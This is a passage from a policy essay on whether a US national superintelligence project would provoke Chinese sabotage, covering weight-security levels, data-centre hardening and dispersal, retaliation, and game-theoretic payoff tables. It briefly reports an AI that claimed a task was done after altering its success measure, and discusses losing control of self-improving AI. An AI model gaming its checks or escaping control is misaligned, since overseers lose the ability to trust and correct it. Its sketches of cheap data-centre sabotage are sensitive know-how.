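A project might still hide its purpose and its progress. Jason Ross Arnold argued in AI Frontiers that rivals can most easily count computing power, chips and data centres, but that these are poor guides to how close a country is to superintelligence. Better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and satellites can't detect them. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less than American developers had on comparable models. Officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also casts doubt on whether great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival reached superintelligence.

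Arnold concludes that this makes the situation less safe, even though it seems to help a leader who wants to hide. A rival that can't see clearly may miss a real bid for dominance, or may attack a data centre that only serves ordinary customers. A country that misses a real bid could lose its independence, so a frightened government may prefer to risk a mistaken attack.

Under the attack test, hiding progress may not be enough. In the earlier example, secrecy prevented an attack because it misled the rival into putting the chance of a controlled monopoly, *q*, at 0.05 instead of 0.3, which cut the value of sabotage from 20 to 7.5. But if the rival knows the project exists and thinks *q* is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.55, its average estimate is 0.3, and sabotage is worth 20 again. Secrecy protects the project only if it makes rivals underestimate the danger, which would be difficult for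 an announced national project. A recursion would be easier to hide in an ordinary commercial data centre than in a guarded compound.

China would also gain more from secrecy than the United States would. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than American ones, because the Chinese government faces fewer restrictions on watching its citizens. Chinese companies publish many of their models, which partly offsets this advantage, but they could stop once a model became valuable enough.

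### What strong security would take

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for AI model weights in a 2024 RAND report. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's company, says they identified 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights and judged which attackers could use each. Security Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, terrorists and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading state hacking agencies. Level 5 (SL5) should stop even those agencies' top-priority operations, and a bid for superintelligence would surely attract some of these.

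*AI Companies Are Not on Track to Secure Model Weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put most of the AI laboratories at SL2 or SL3 and estimated that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and development. A security expert told Gladstone that even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". Reaching SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. A former Israeli intelligence officer said that even people who understood computer security underestimated how difficult SL5 would be.

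Both main plans for a national project aim for about this level. Aschenbrenner wants data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Gladstone would have intelligence agencies help design the buildings and chips, and would have sensitive parts made in America again. A former intelligence official told its researchers that the only guaranteed defence was to control every component from the mine to the finished building. Bringing the supply chains home would take years, and until then China could slow the project by delivering parts late and blaming high demand.

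By 2026 the work had become more organised. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force described a group of about 40 people from across the industry who wanted to give American laboratories the option of SL5 within three years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is the first version of a standard for AI data centres. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings, to protect against sabotage as well as theft. In its June memorandum, the White House also told agencies to build high-security computing facilities. These efforts make strong security more likely by about 2030, though engineers still have to build it.

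Strong security would also slow the project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting ideas against the most capable states could require isolated sites, intensive vetting, and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would slow research a lot, including safety research. If a leader with a six-month advantage worked 25 per cent more slowly than its rival, it would lose the whole advantage in two years (6 ÷ 0.25 = 24 months). Gladstone argues that a laboratory China can steal from has no real lead to lose. That is a good reason to accept some delay, but hardening and speed still conflict. If safety research suffered too, the risk of losing control of the AI would rise, giving the rival more reason to attack.

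### Theft and destruction

A project that is secure against theft may still be easy to sabotage. Gladstone complains that RAND's security levels cover the theft of weights but not attacks meant to destroy computing equipment. Its researchers toured a large data centre with former special forces soldiers, one of whom thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key part of the site. The site's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Protecting the building, which had cost about $2 billion, against that attack would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

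Fixes like this are the best argument for hardening because they are cheap, don't look like preparations for world domination, and would take away some of a rival's easiest options. But they would not stop missiles, and Gladstone accepts that perfect security is impossible. It wants security good enough that the United States could trace any successful attack and retaliate. That would raise the cost of attacking, *C*, more than it would reduce the damage.

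Gladstone also argues that if a rival destroyed the project's secure data centre, the United States would have to stop work or move to a less secure one, where spies could steal the model. Hendrycks pointed out to Gladstone's researchers that this problem exists only in a race. If both countries merely wanted to stop each other from reaching superintelligence, a country that lost a data centre could store its model's weights safely and wait.

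The obvious protection against missiles is to put the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If an ordinary data centre takes 18 months, an underground one would take 4.5 to 7.5 years. The money is less of an obstacle than it was when they wrote, given what the largest companies now spend on data centres, but the delay would still use up any lead measured in months. Unlike Iran's cylinders of uranium, a buried data centre would also need power lines and cooling equipment at the surface, which an attacker could hit instead.

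### Spreading the chips across many sites

Dispersal looks more practical than burial. Suppose a rival can attack four times, with a 70 per cent chance of success each time. If all the project's chips are in one compound, the rival has a probability of 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99 per cent, of disabling them. If the chips are spread evenly over 20 sites, four attacks on different sites will disable an average of 4 × 0.7 ÷ 20, or 14 per cent, of them. A training run that would have taken 100 days then takes about 116. Dispersal also helped Amazon's customers after the Iranian strikes.

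A national project that pooled the country's chips in a few compounds would give up much of the dispersal the United States already has. But securing 20 sites to SL5 would cost far more than securing one, and each extra site would need more staff who might leak secrets. The project would also have to guard the cables between sites, and Gladstone's sources warned that even private fibre-optic lines were vulnerable to well-equipped states.

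Dispersal protects less against cyberattacks, because the sites might share software that a single attack could corrupt. But in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis doubts that such an attack would stop a project. He notes that different sites may use different hardware, and that operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. If an attacker spoiled a training run, the developers could go back to the last good copy of the model.

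Abecassis has also seen players sabotage each other's AI projects in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Both the American and Chinese projects typically slowed down, but he had not yet come across a game in which spying, hacking or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that this is a small sample, and the results depend largely on the players' assumptions about sabotage. But the pattern fits the record of attacks on nuclear programmes, most of which caused delay.

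This should encourage an advocate of dominance, but it isn't enough. An attack that only delays the American project still works if it lets China catch up. To keep its lead, the United States would have to slow China by as much in return.

### Finishing before rivals can act

A project that rivals could see and damage might still succeed if it moved fast enough. Abecassis raises this as a criticism of MAIM, not as advice to race. He doesn't say how fast that would be. Hendrycks and Khoja took him to mean days to weeks, but they expect months to years.

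Rivals are much more likely to stop a slow recursion than a fast one. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance each week of noticing a recursion and need four weeks to organise an attack. If the recursion takes three weeks, it will be over before they can attack, even if they notice it on the first day. If it takes 26 weeks, they can attack in time as long as they notice it within the first 22. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 per cent.

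Current evidence favours the slower estimates. If superintelligence is five years of ordinary progress away, the twofold speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic would still leave two and a half years. Even the naive extrapolation that Cotra mentioned, which reaches superintelligence within a year, would give rivals months to act. A recursion lasting days would require AI researchers to overcome the shortage of chips for experiments, which nobody has shown they can do. A very fast recursion remains possible, however, because a full one has never been run.

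Reaching superintelligence would not immediately make the project safe. Its data centres would stay just as easy to bomb until the AI had designed better defences and the armed forces had installed them. The main exception is software, where the AI might quickly find ways to block cyberattacks or disrupt a rival's command networks.

A rival that believed in a very fast recursion would also have little reason to wait for one to begin. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology, so some of the work might already be done. Abecassis wants deterrence to start much earlier, when advanced chips are made or concentrated in large data centres. A national project would cross a line like that when it began to pool the country's chips. If American officials persuaded Beijing that a recursion would take only days, they might therefore hasten the attack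 they hoped to escape. Arnold fears that each side would plan to strike because it expected the other to strike first.

### Why protection may invite an earlier attack

Hardening has a similar timing problem. In the attack test, it lowers *s*, the share of the danger that sabotage would remove, but only once the defences are ready. Suppose the rival faces a total danger of 40, as in the earlier example, and would lose 15 by attacking.

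| When the rival attacks | *s* | Saved by sabotage | Gain after a cost of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the defences are ready | 0.5 | 20 | 5 |
| After they are ready | 0.2 | 8 | −7 |

If the United States were not building defences, the rival could wait a year to see whether the project failed on its own. The defences would force it to choose between attacking soon and never attacking. This is the commitment problem again on a smaller scale, because the ability to resist sabotage is a form of future power. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor before it began operating. An attack on a half-built data centre would probably also kill fewer people, which would make *C* smaller.

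Hardening may also change what rivals believe, which is why MAIM discourages it. If a fortified project raised Beijing's estimate of *q* from 0.3 to 0.4, sabotage before the defences were ready would be worth 25 instead of 20. The effect would depend on what the United States built. A published security standard that every AI company followed would look fairly innocent, since banks and hospitals need protection from hackers too, but a data centre under a mountain would look much more suspicious.

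Hardening is therefore safest before rivals are alarmed. If China put *q* at only 0.05, sabotage would be worth 7.5, and China would let the builders finish. By the time it had raised its estimate to 0.3, *s* would already be down to 0.2. Gladstone urges the government to start building at once, mainly because secure sites and chips take so long to produce. The chance to finish before China is alarmed is another reason to start now. Aschenbrenner, however, expects a scare to come first and the project after it. The United States would then begin its defences just when China had most reason to attack, and might need several years to finish them.

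## Second reply: rivals will not dare or will not know when

An advocate of dominance can admit that an American project would be visible and easy to damage for years, and still doubt that anyone would attack it. The United States could hit back with nuclear weapons, and nobody has bombed the weapons programme of a nuclear-armed great power. An attacker would also have to choose when to strike, and there may never be an obvious moment as AI progresses.

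### What Washington threatens now

American policy already includes a broad threat to retaliate against cyberattacks. In their critique of MAIM, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney cite the 2018 nuclear posture review, in which the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. They argue that China would therefore risk nuclear war if it hacked an American AI project. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 is less drastic but mentions AI directly. According to *Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy* (2026), the White House wrote that it would not confine its responses to the "cyber" realm. It also wanted the government to secure the "data, infrastructure and models" behind American leadership in AI.

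Neither document clearly promises to defend a data centre. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that the AI Action Plan of July 2025 declared data centre construction a national security imperative, but that is a reason to build quickly. AI was still not a designated sector of critical infrastructure in August 2026, when *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal to make it one. Designation would bring federal services and resources, which is much less than a guarantee of retaliation. The same month, the defence writer Balents (2026) argued in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn't Ready* that policy had not caught up with Iran's attacks on Amazon.

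### Declaring data centres protected

Emily Harding proposes a clearer threat in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, written after those attacks. Washington would announce that it regards an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States. It would leave the list of companies vague, so that the threat covers many of them without limiting the government's options, and would respond to the first test with "decisive force".

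Wildeford and Delaney describe a stronger version, though they don't recommend it outright. The United States would commit in advance to massive retaliation for any sabotage of its AI, while hardening its projects and hiding their progress. They call this risky but say it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. A reader commenting on their article called such a threat "effective hardening" and thought it plausible but destabilising. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, advises anyone who favours racing over MAIM to seek a credible commitment to severe retaliation. Mazarr does not favour a bid for dominance, but he also wants the United States to be able to retaliate with a wide range of tools, so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

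The war in the Gulf is a poor test of these ideas because Iran was already at war when it attacked data centres. It hit Amazon's data centres and, a month later, damaged one belonging to Oracle in Dubai, according to Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*. It then declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) also cites attacks in Russia and Ukraine, but those countries were at war too. The threat of American bombing could do little to deter Iran because American aircraft were already bombing it, whereas China at peace would have a great deal to lose.

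In the Modern War Institute article, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write that a site inside the United States or China has some protection from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks". That protection would be weaker in a war over Taiwan. Delaney points out that an attack on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting.

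### Missiles and covert sabotage

Retaliation is most believable as a response to a missile attack. Delaney notes that China seems unable to fire its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, in a way that would show the United States they weren't nuclear. American commanders would have to guess whether they were while the missiles were in the air. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thinks that launching missiles at many data centres would probably lead to full-scale war, perhaps almost automatically.

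Covert sabotage is much harder to punish. Delaney's list of possible Chinese actions includes secretly hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that well-hidden sabotage could leave few signs of intrusion and cause "minimal diplomatic fallout". Security professionals interviewed for *America's Superintelligence Project* thought it quite possible that China would notice that an American laboratory was close to superintelligence, steal what it needed to reproduce the work, and then deniably sabotage the laboratory while Chinese companies finished the job.

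Attribution matters more to the American threat than to the Chinese one. A sabotaged project fails whether or not anyone knows who did it, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but Washington can't punish an attacker it can't identify. AI may make attackers harder to identify. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a simulated committee of the National Security Council had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One key need was to work out who or what was responsible. If AI agents can attack without orders from any government, a president who retaliates too quickly might start a war with an innocent country.

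Foreign states already use or prepare some of the milder methods:

- Theft. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, described industrial-scale campaigns, mainly from China, to extract American AI models, as reported in Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).
- Access for later attacks. American agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers are placing themselves inside critical infrastructure networks, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026).
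- Propaganda. Some members of Congress suspect China-linked groups of stirring up opposition to new data centres, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that wants to punish China for this, reports that they have asked the administration to investigate.

The allegation about propaganda is unproven, and none of these activities amounts to wrecking a training run. But they show that the prospect of American retaliation has not kept rivals away from American networks. A state that already has access to a network for spying has also completed one of the steps needed to sabotage it.

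### Whether a rival would know when to act

Wildeford and Delaney's other main argument is that rivals will not know when to strike, because nothing in AI development is as unmistakable as a nuclear launch. They warn of "salami slicing", in which the United States approaches superintelligence by steps that are each too small to justify a war. If each training run were 30 per cent larger than the last, nine steps would make the runs more than ten times as large (1.3⁹ ≈ 10.6), but no single step would look like an emergency. Training AI is also a normal commercial activity today, so Chinese leaders would have to change their idea of what counts as aggression before they could order missile strikes on data centres.

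Rivals may never become convinced that they need to act. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and see no moment of severe disadvantage approaching. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. One reader of Delaney's review doubts that a group of elderly party officials would ever be sure enough of the danger to risk war over it. Chinese technology companies could always assure the officials that China was only slightly behind.

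Hendrycks and Khoja reply that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones, and that norms change when strategic realities do. They say mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Routine work by spies and military hackers would also give China's leaders options before they had made up their minds about superintelligence.

American planning gives some support to this reply. Jacob Stokes of CNAS, a former White House official, said in September 2026 that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures against a Chinese AGI project, including military strikes on data centres (South China Morning Post, reposted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*). CNAS also recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene. But Stokes can contemplate such strikes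 even though China has nuclear weapons, so it would be rash to assume that nobody in Beijing is considering strikes on American data centres.

As for the missing red line, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that laws often require people to act "reasonably" without defining the word, and still affect how they behave. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who don't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down but would probably be bolder if they knew nobody would fire.

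Advocates of dominance can't easily dismiss this answer, because they need it themselves. Harding wants Washington's own threat to be ambiguous. If vagueness ruins a Chinese threat to sabotage American AI, it should also weaken an American threat to retaliate. In his paper for MIRI, Abecassis says successful deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it. Harding's proposal only partly meets the first condition.

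Uncertainty about timing also matters much more for a missile strike than for covert sabotage. A strike has to come at the right moment, because the attacker may get only one chance and faces the full consequences even if the alarm was false. Sabotage can begin early, intensify as the evidence becomes clearer and stop if it was a mistake, so a rival that chose it would not need to identify a decisive moment.

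A rival's confusion does not make the United States safe either. Wildeford and Delaney fear that Washington would take a serious Chinese threat for a bluff, and Delaney adds that China has issued many "final warnings" without acting on them. Mowshowitz argues that MAIM needs common knowledge, meaning that each government must believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and would try to stop it, and that the attempt would either succeed or escalate to total war. He sees a central danger in a threat that is "real but not believed", because the United States would then make its bid expecting no response, and China would attack. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The channel could reduce this danger if the two sides used it to explain what would alarm them.

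### How much retaliation is enough

In the attack test, a rival attacks when *s*(*qL* + *rM*) is greater than *C*, so a threat of retaliation deters it only by making *C* at least as large as the danger that sabotage would remove. In the basic example that danger was 20. Suppose the harm to China from a nuclear war would be 200, twice the harm from an American monopoly. If conventional retaliation for a missile attack would mean a loss of 10, adding a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war brings *C* to 20 (10 + 0.05 × 200 = 20). An open attack on the American homeland would surely carry more than a 5 per cent risk of nuclear war, so at these values the advocates are right that retaliation would deter a missile attack.

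The threat works less well against covert sabotage. Suppose China loses 1 unit by carrying out the operation, the United States has a 40 per cent chance of identifying the culprit, and it would then have a 75 per cent chance of responding in a way that makes China lose 20. China's expected loss is 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 × 20 = 7. Threatening a nuclear war in which China would lose 200 would deter less. If China thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that Washington would start one over a spoiled training run, that threat adds just 0.4 × 0.02 × 200 = 1.6 to its expected loss. The smaller threat deters more because China finds it more credible, which favours Mazarr's wide range of tools over a promise of massive retaliation.

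The figures in the table are all invented. It assumes that covert sabotage removes 20 per cent of the danger and causes a loss of 7. A missile attack removes 50 per cent but causes a loss of 50, because it carries a 20 per cent chance of nuclear war on top of the conventional retaliation. The risk of the Americans losing control stays at 0.1, and the loss if that happens is 100.

| What China expects | Saved by covert sabotage | Saved by missile attack | What China does |
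|---|---|---|---|
| 30% chance of a monopoly that would cost it 50 | 5 | 12.5 | Nothing |
| 30% chance of one that would cost it 100 | 8 | 20 | Covert sabotage |
| 30% chance of one that would cost it 200 | 14 | 35 | Covert sabotage |
| 60% chance of one that would cost it 200 | 26 | 65 | Either is worthwhile |

In the last row, where China regards American domination as no better than nuclear war, the chance of nuclear war would have to reach 27.5 per cent to deter a missile attack, compared with 5 per cent in the second row. Hendrycks and colleagues use the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which expressed much the same preference, to explain why officials might accept a high risk of losing control of AI. A government that thought this way would also accept a high risk of retaliation.

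The main weakness in the argument that rivals would not dare is that advocates of a national project, to win money and support, have to say that it is likely to work and that the prize is enormous. *America's Superintelligence Project* promises "a decisive – possibly permanent – advantage" over America's adversaries. Chinese officials can read that too, and the more of them believe it, the less they will fear American retaliation. Advocates could avoid the problem by promising only a modest lead, but a modest lead would hardly justify the project.

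Delaney roughly estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give the whole sequence a probability of about 25 per cent. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4).

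If a public commitment to retaliate lowered both of the 60 per cent figures to 40, the chance of an attack would fall from 42 per cent to 28. The chance that sabotage stopped the American bid would fall from 25 per cent to 11. But the chance of an attack with neither side giving way would still be 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6). The commitment would prevent some attacks but make the remaining ones more dangerous, because a president who had promised to respond would find it harder to settle.

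Washington might instead respond to covert sabotage with sabotage of its own. One reader of Delaney's review expects this, since hawks would find it easier to argue for more hacking than for a wider war. The threat would be believable, and China has an AI industry to lose. But if each country kept damaging the other's projects, both would slow down, which is much of what MAIM is supposed to achieve.

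Delaney advises supporters of racing to combine threats with reassurance. He wants the United States to persuade China that it does not plan to use a decisive advantage to crush China. In the table, reducing the expected loss from 100 to 50 stops even covert sabotage, which the threat of retaliation did not do. However, China would have to believe a promise about how the United States would use power that nobody could later take away.

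## Third reply: China will race anyway, and the winner can be trusted

A president who feared Chinese sabotage could decide not to bid for superintelligence. Advocates of dominance answer that China would then build it first. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a decisive Chinese advantage in AI would make America's economic and military dominance "evaporate". Some advocates add that no one need fear an American victory, because the winner could share the gains.

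In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the case for racing depends on several claims all being true. AI must be able to give one country a decisive advantage, America must be able to build such AI soon enough to make racing worthwhile, and American supremacy must be desirable. Racing must also remain the best choice after rivals react. Advocates mostly address this last claim by saying that China would race whatever America did.

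### A game with two kinds of China

The race-anyway argument depends on what China would do if America stopped. The table uses invented values to show how good each outcome would be for the United States. In every column, China races if America does. The columns differ only in how China responds if America holds back.

| | China would stop if America did | China races regardless |
|---|---|---|
| America holds back | 6 | −10 |
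| America races | 4 | 4 |

If *c* is the chance that China would stop, restraint is better when

6*c* − 10(1 − *c*) > 4

so *c* has to exceed 87.5 per cent. An American who held these values and had any serious doubt about China would race. With the values Katzke and Futerman use (10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind), *c* would only have to exceed 10 per cent. People who agree completely about China can therefore still disagree about racing, because they differ on how bad a race would be.

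America could hold back while watching China, and resume racing if it caught China doing so. The race-anyway argument usually leaves out this option and compares racing only with stopping for good. Suppose the lost time would cut the value of racing from 4 to 3. If *c* is the chance that China also holds back, restraint is better when 6*c* + 3(1 − *c*) > 4, so *c* has to exceed only a third. If Chinese laboratories are six months behind, a three-month pause would halve the American lead. Because the pause has to be short, American intelligence would have to notice Chinese cheating within weeks.

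Milder restraint would set America back even less in the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety measures would have an effect "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

In *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026), Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du call the contest a prisoner's dilemma. Washington fears that slowing down would let China catch up, and Beijing fears that slowing down would leave it further behind. In a true prisoner's dilemma *c* is zero, because China would do better by racing even if America stopped. Zhang and Du still see room for narrow cooperation, since neither country wants an AI-enabled cyberattack to spread through software they both use.

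### What Chinese laboratories and officials say

Chinese laboratories now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI but also sees risks for human oversight, as Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits*. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers set out five levels of self-improving AI, according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026). Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to a LessWrong post by jacquesthibs (2026), *Trump on superintelligence*.

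Leading Chinese companies are racing, or want to, if "racing" means trying to automate AI research. But that is different from a state project to dominate the world. Mateusz found in early 2025 that the Communist Party had not said whether it wanted decisive AI. It treated AI as one priority among many and cared mostly about particular applications. Nearly two years later, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though he warns that this could change quickly.

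The government's own statements point both ways. In May 2026 the head of a state research academy wrote in Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, that Xi Jinping regards faster AI development as a strategic question for China (Yu, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). Xi then told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should "always remain under human control". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) traces this worry back to a safety framework of September 2024, in which Chinese regulators said they could not rule out that AI might copy itself and seek power. A year later they added the possibility of a sudden leap in its intelligence. The latest framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, as Thorbecke (2026) notes in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*

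On 16 November 2026 Qiushi went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect of it and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in an outlet this authoritative. Some readers took the article as the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for slowing down.

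Chinese leaders who believed the article would have their own reason to want a mutual halt, so the article is evidence for a higher *c*, though it does not show that they would stop because America had. The public record does not support putting *c* at 87.5 per cent, but a figure above a third is quite defensible. The case for American restraint therefore depends heavily on whether America could detect Chinese cheating in time.

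### The September calls to slow down

The closest thing to a test came in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to "pace the frontier". He wrote that AI had been advancing faster since about the summer, and that recursive self-improvement had begun to appear across the industry and, if unchecked, could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him, a rare agreement among rivals.

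On 22 September OpenAI said fully autonomous self-improvement had not yet happened and nobody should pursue it unless they could do so safely. It also called for international cooperation on standards. Zhang's *当AI开始自己升级自己，人类如何握住方向盘？* (2026), a Chinese news article that quotes both companies, includes an interview with Ma Xingjun, a researcher at Fudan University who is trying to make self-improvement safe. His team had seen AI report a task as finished after altering the measure of success. He still thought talk of an AI apocalypse was exaggerated.

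Beijing dismissed the American warnings as fearmongering, and Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that China would not slow AI development. In an essay that week, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six main risks from AI, including threats to the political regime, but did not mention human extinction. He also called American models, including Anthropic's Mythos, a danger to Chinese infrastructure.

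Advocates of dominance can fairly cite this refusal, but it is weak support because China turned down a request from foreign companies, not an offer from the American government to stop as well. A country that is behind has little reason to accept a general slowdown that would preserve its rival's lead. Beijing might respond differently to a verified halt on both sides, but nobody has asked whether it would accept one.

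### Guardrails without a slowdown

The two governments have talked about AI more than their rhetoric suggests. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held their first AI dialogue in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. During Xi's state visit that month, they agreed to hold a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the talks must not drift towards global governance.

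Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the only real detail, saying both leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. But neither government has explained how this would work, as Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), and China's short record of the meeting adds little.

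Both countries could keep that promise while racing to superintelligence as fast as they liked. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent separates the pledge from the competition and says that American laboratories need to keep their lead. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad.

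RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) urged Trump to seek a deal to prevent a race to dangerous superintelligence. The guardrails fall far short of such a deal. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### A race that nobody wins

In the game so far, the winner controls what it builds. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, rejects that assumption. When the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed its AGI programme, he called the idea a "suicide race" (Tegmark, *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, 2024). He expects AGI to improve itself at a terrifying rate, and nobody knows how to align its goals with ours. He wants America to build narrower "Tool AI" for industry, science and defence instead.

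The case for racing depends heavily on the chance of losing control of superintelligence. To use invented values, suppose the US government values superintelligence at 10 if America controls it, −10 if China does and −100 if nobody does, and values a world without it at 0.

| Chance that the winner loses control | America finishes first | China finishes first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | −19 |
| 90% | −89 | −91 |

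Who wins matters a great deal if the chance of losing control of a superintelligence is 10 per cent, but hardly at all if it is 90 per cent. At the lower figure, an American victory is nearly as good as nobody building one. Tegmark's view is close to the higher figure, but he overstates how far experts agree with him when he writes that the world's leading experts see no way to control such a system. Amodei and Altman also fear losing control, but they treat it as a danger that slower development could reduce.

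Even if Tegmark is right, America should not necessarily stop alone, because a Chinese superintelligence would escape control too. Only an agreement binding both countries would be worth much. Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the same danger. In *The free world must prevail*, another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the risks are greatest in a tight race and that every month of lead will matter for safety. That is true if the leader spends those months on safety, but a leader worried about being overtaken may not.

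### What the winner would do next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen, the pseudonymous writer who passed on Steve Hsu's impressions of China, asks what would happen after an American victory. He supposes that America reaches AGI a year or two before China. Xi then realises his mistake and declares a national emergency, and China starts racing for the first time. For a year, only America has millions of AGIs. It could try to wreck China's AI programmes by hacking, seek United Nations approval for air strikes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy rapid economic growth until China catches up.

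Gwern doubts that an American government would choose any option that kept its monopoly. He compares the choice to the one America faced after 1945, when the mathematician John von Neumann's idea of bombing Moscow at once might have preserved American nuclear supremacy but was never going to happen. He also thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project should have faced the question once they knew that Germany had no serious bomb project. He thinks asking the AGIs for a plan doesn't solve the problem if the government would refuse to carry out any plan that would work.

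The objection is strongest when the winner's lead is modest. If recursive self-improvement produced an AI far beyond AGI, the winner might be able to disable foreign projects without killing anyone, which would be easier to order than a lethal attack. But an advocate who relies on this is planning to sabotage every rival, and those rivals would probably act first.

### The offer of a share

The most considered answer to Gwern's question is Amodei's "entente", which he set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead by securing its supply chain, developing AI quickly and limiting its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing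 to compete.

Amodei's later statements are in some tension. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, he wrote that America and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one, because AI can help build better AI. By September 2026 he was asking the industry to slow that process down. A coalition can want both a lead and a slower pace, but it would have to get China to slow down too, and China has no reason to help the coalition stay ahead.

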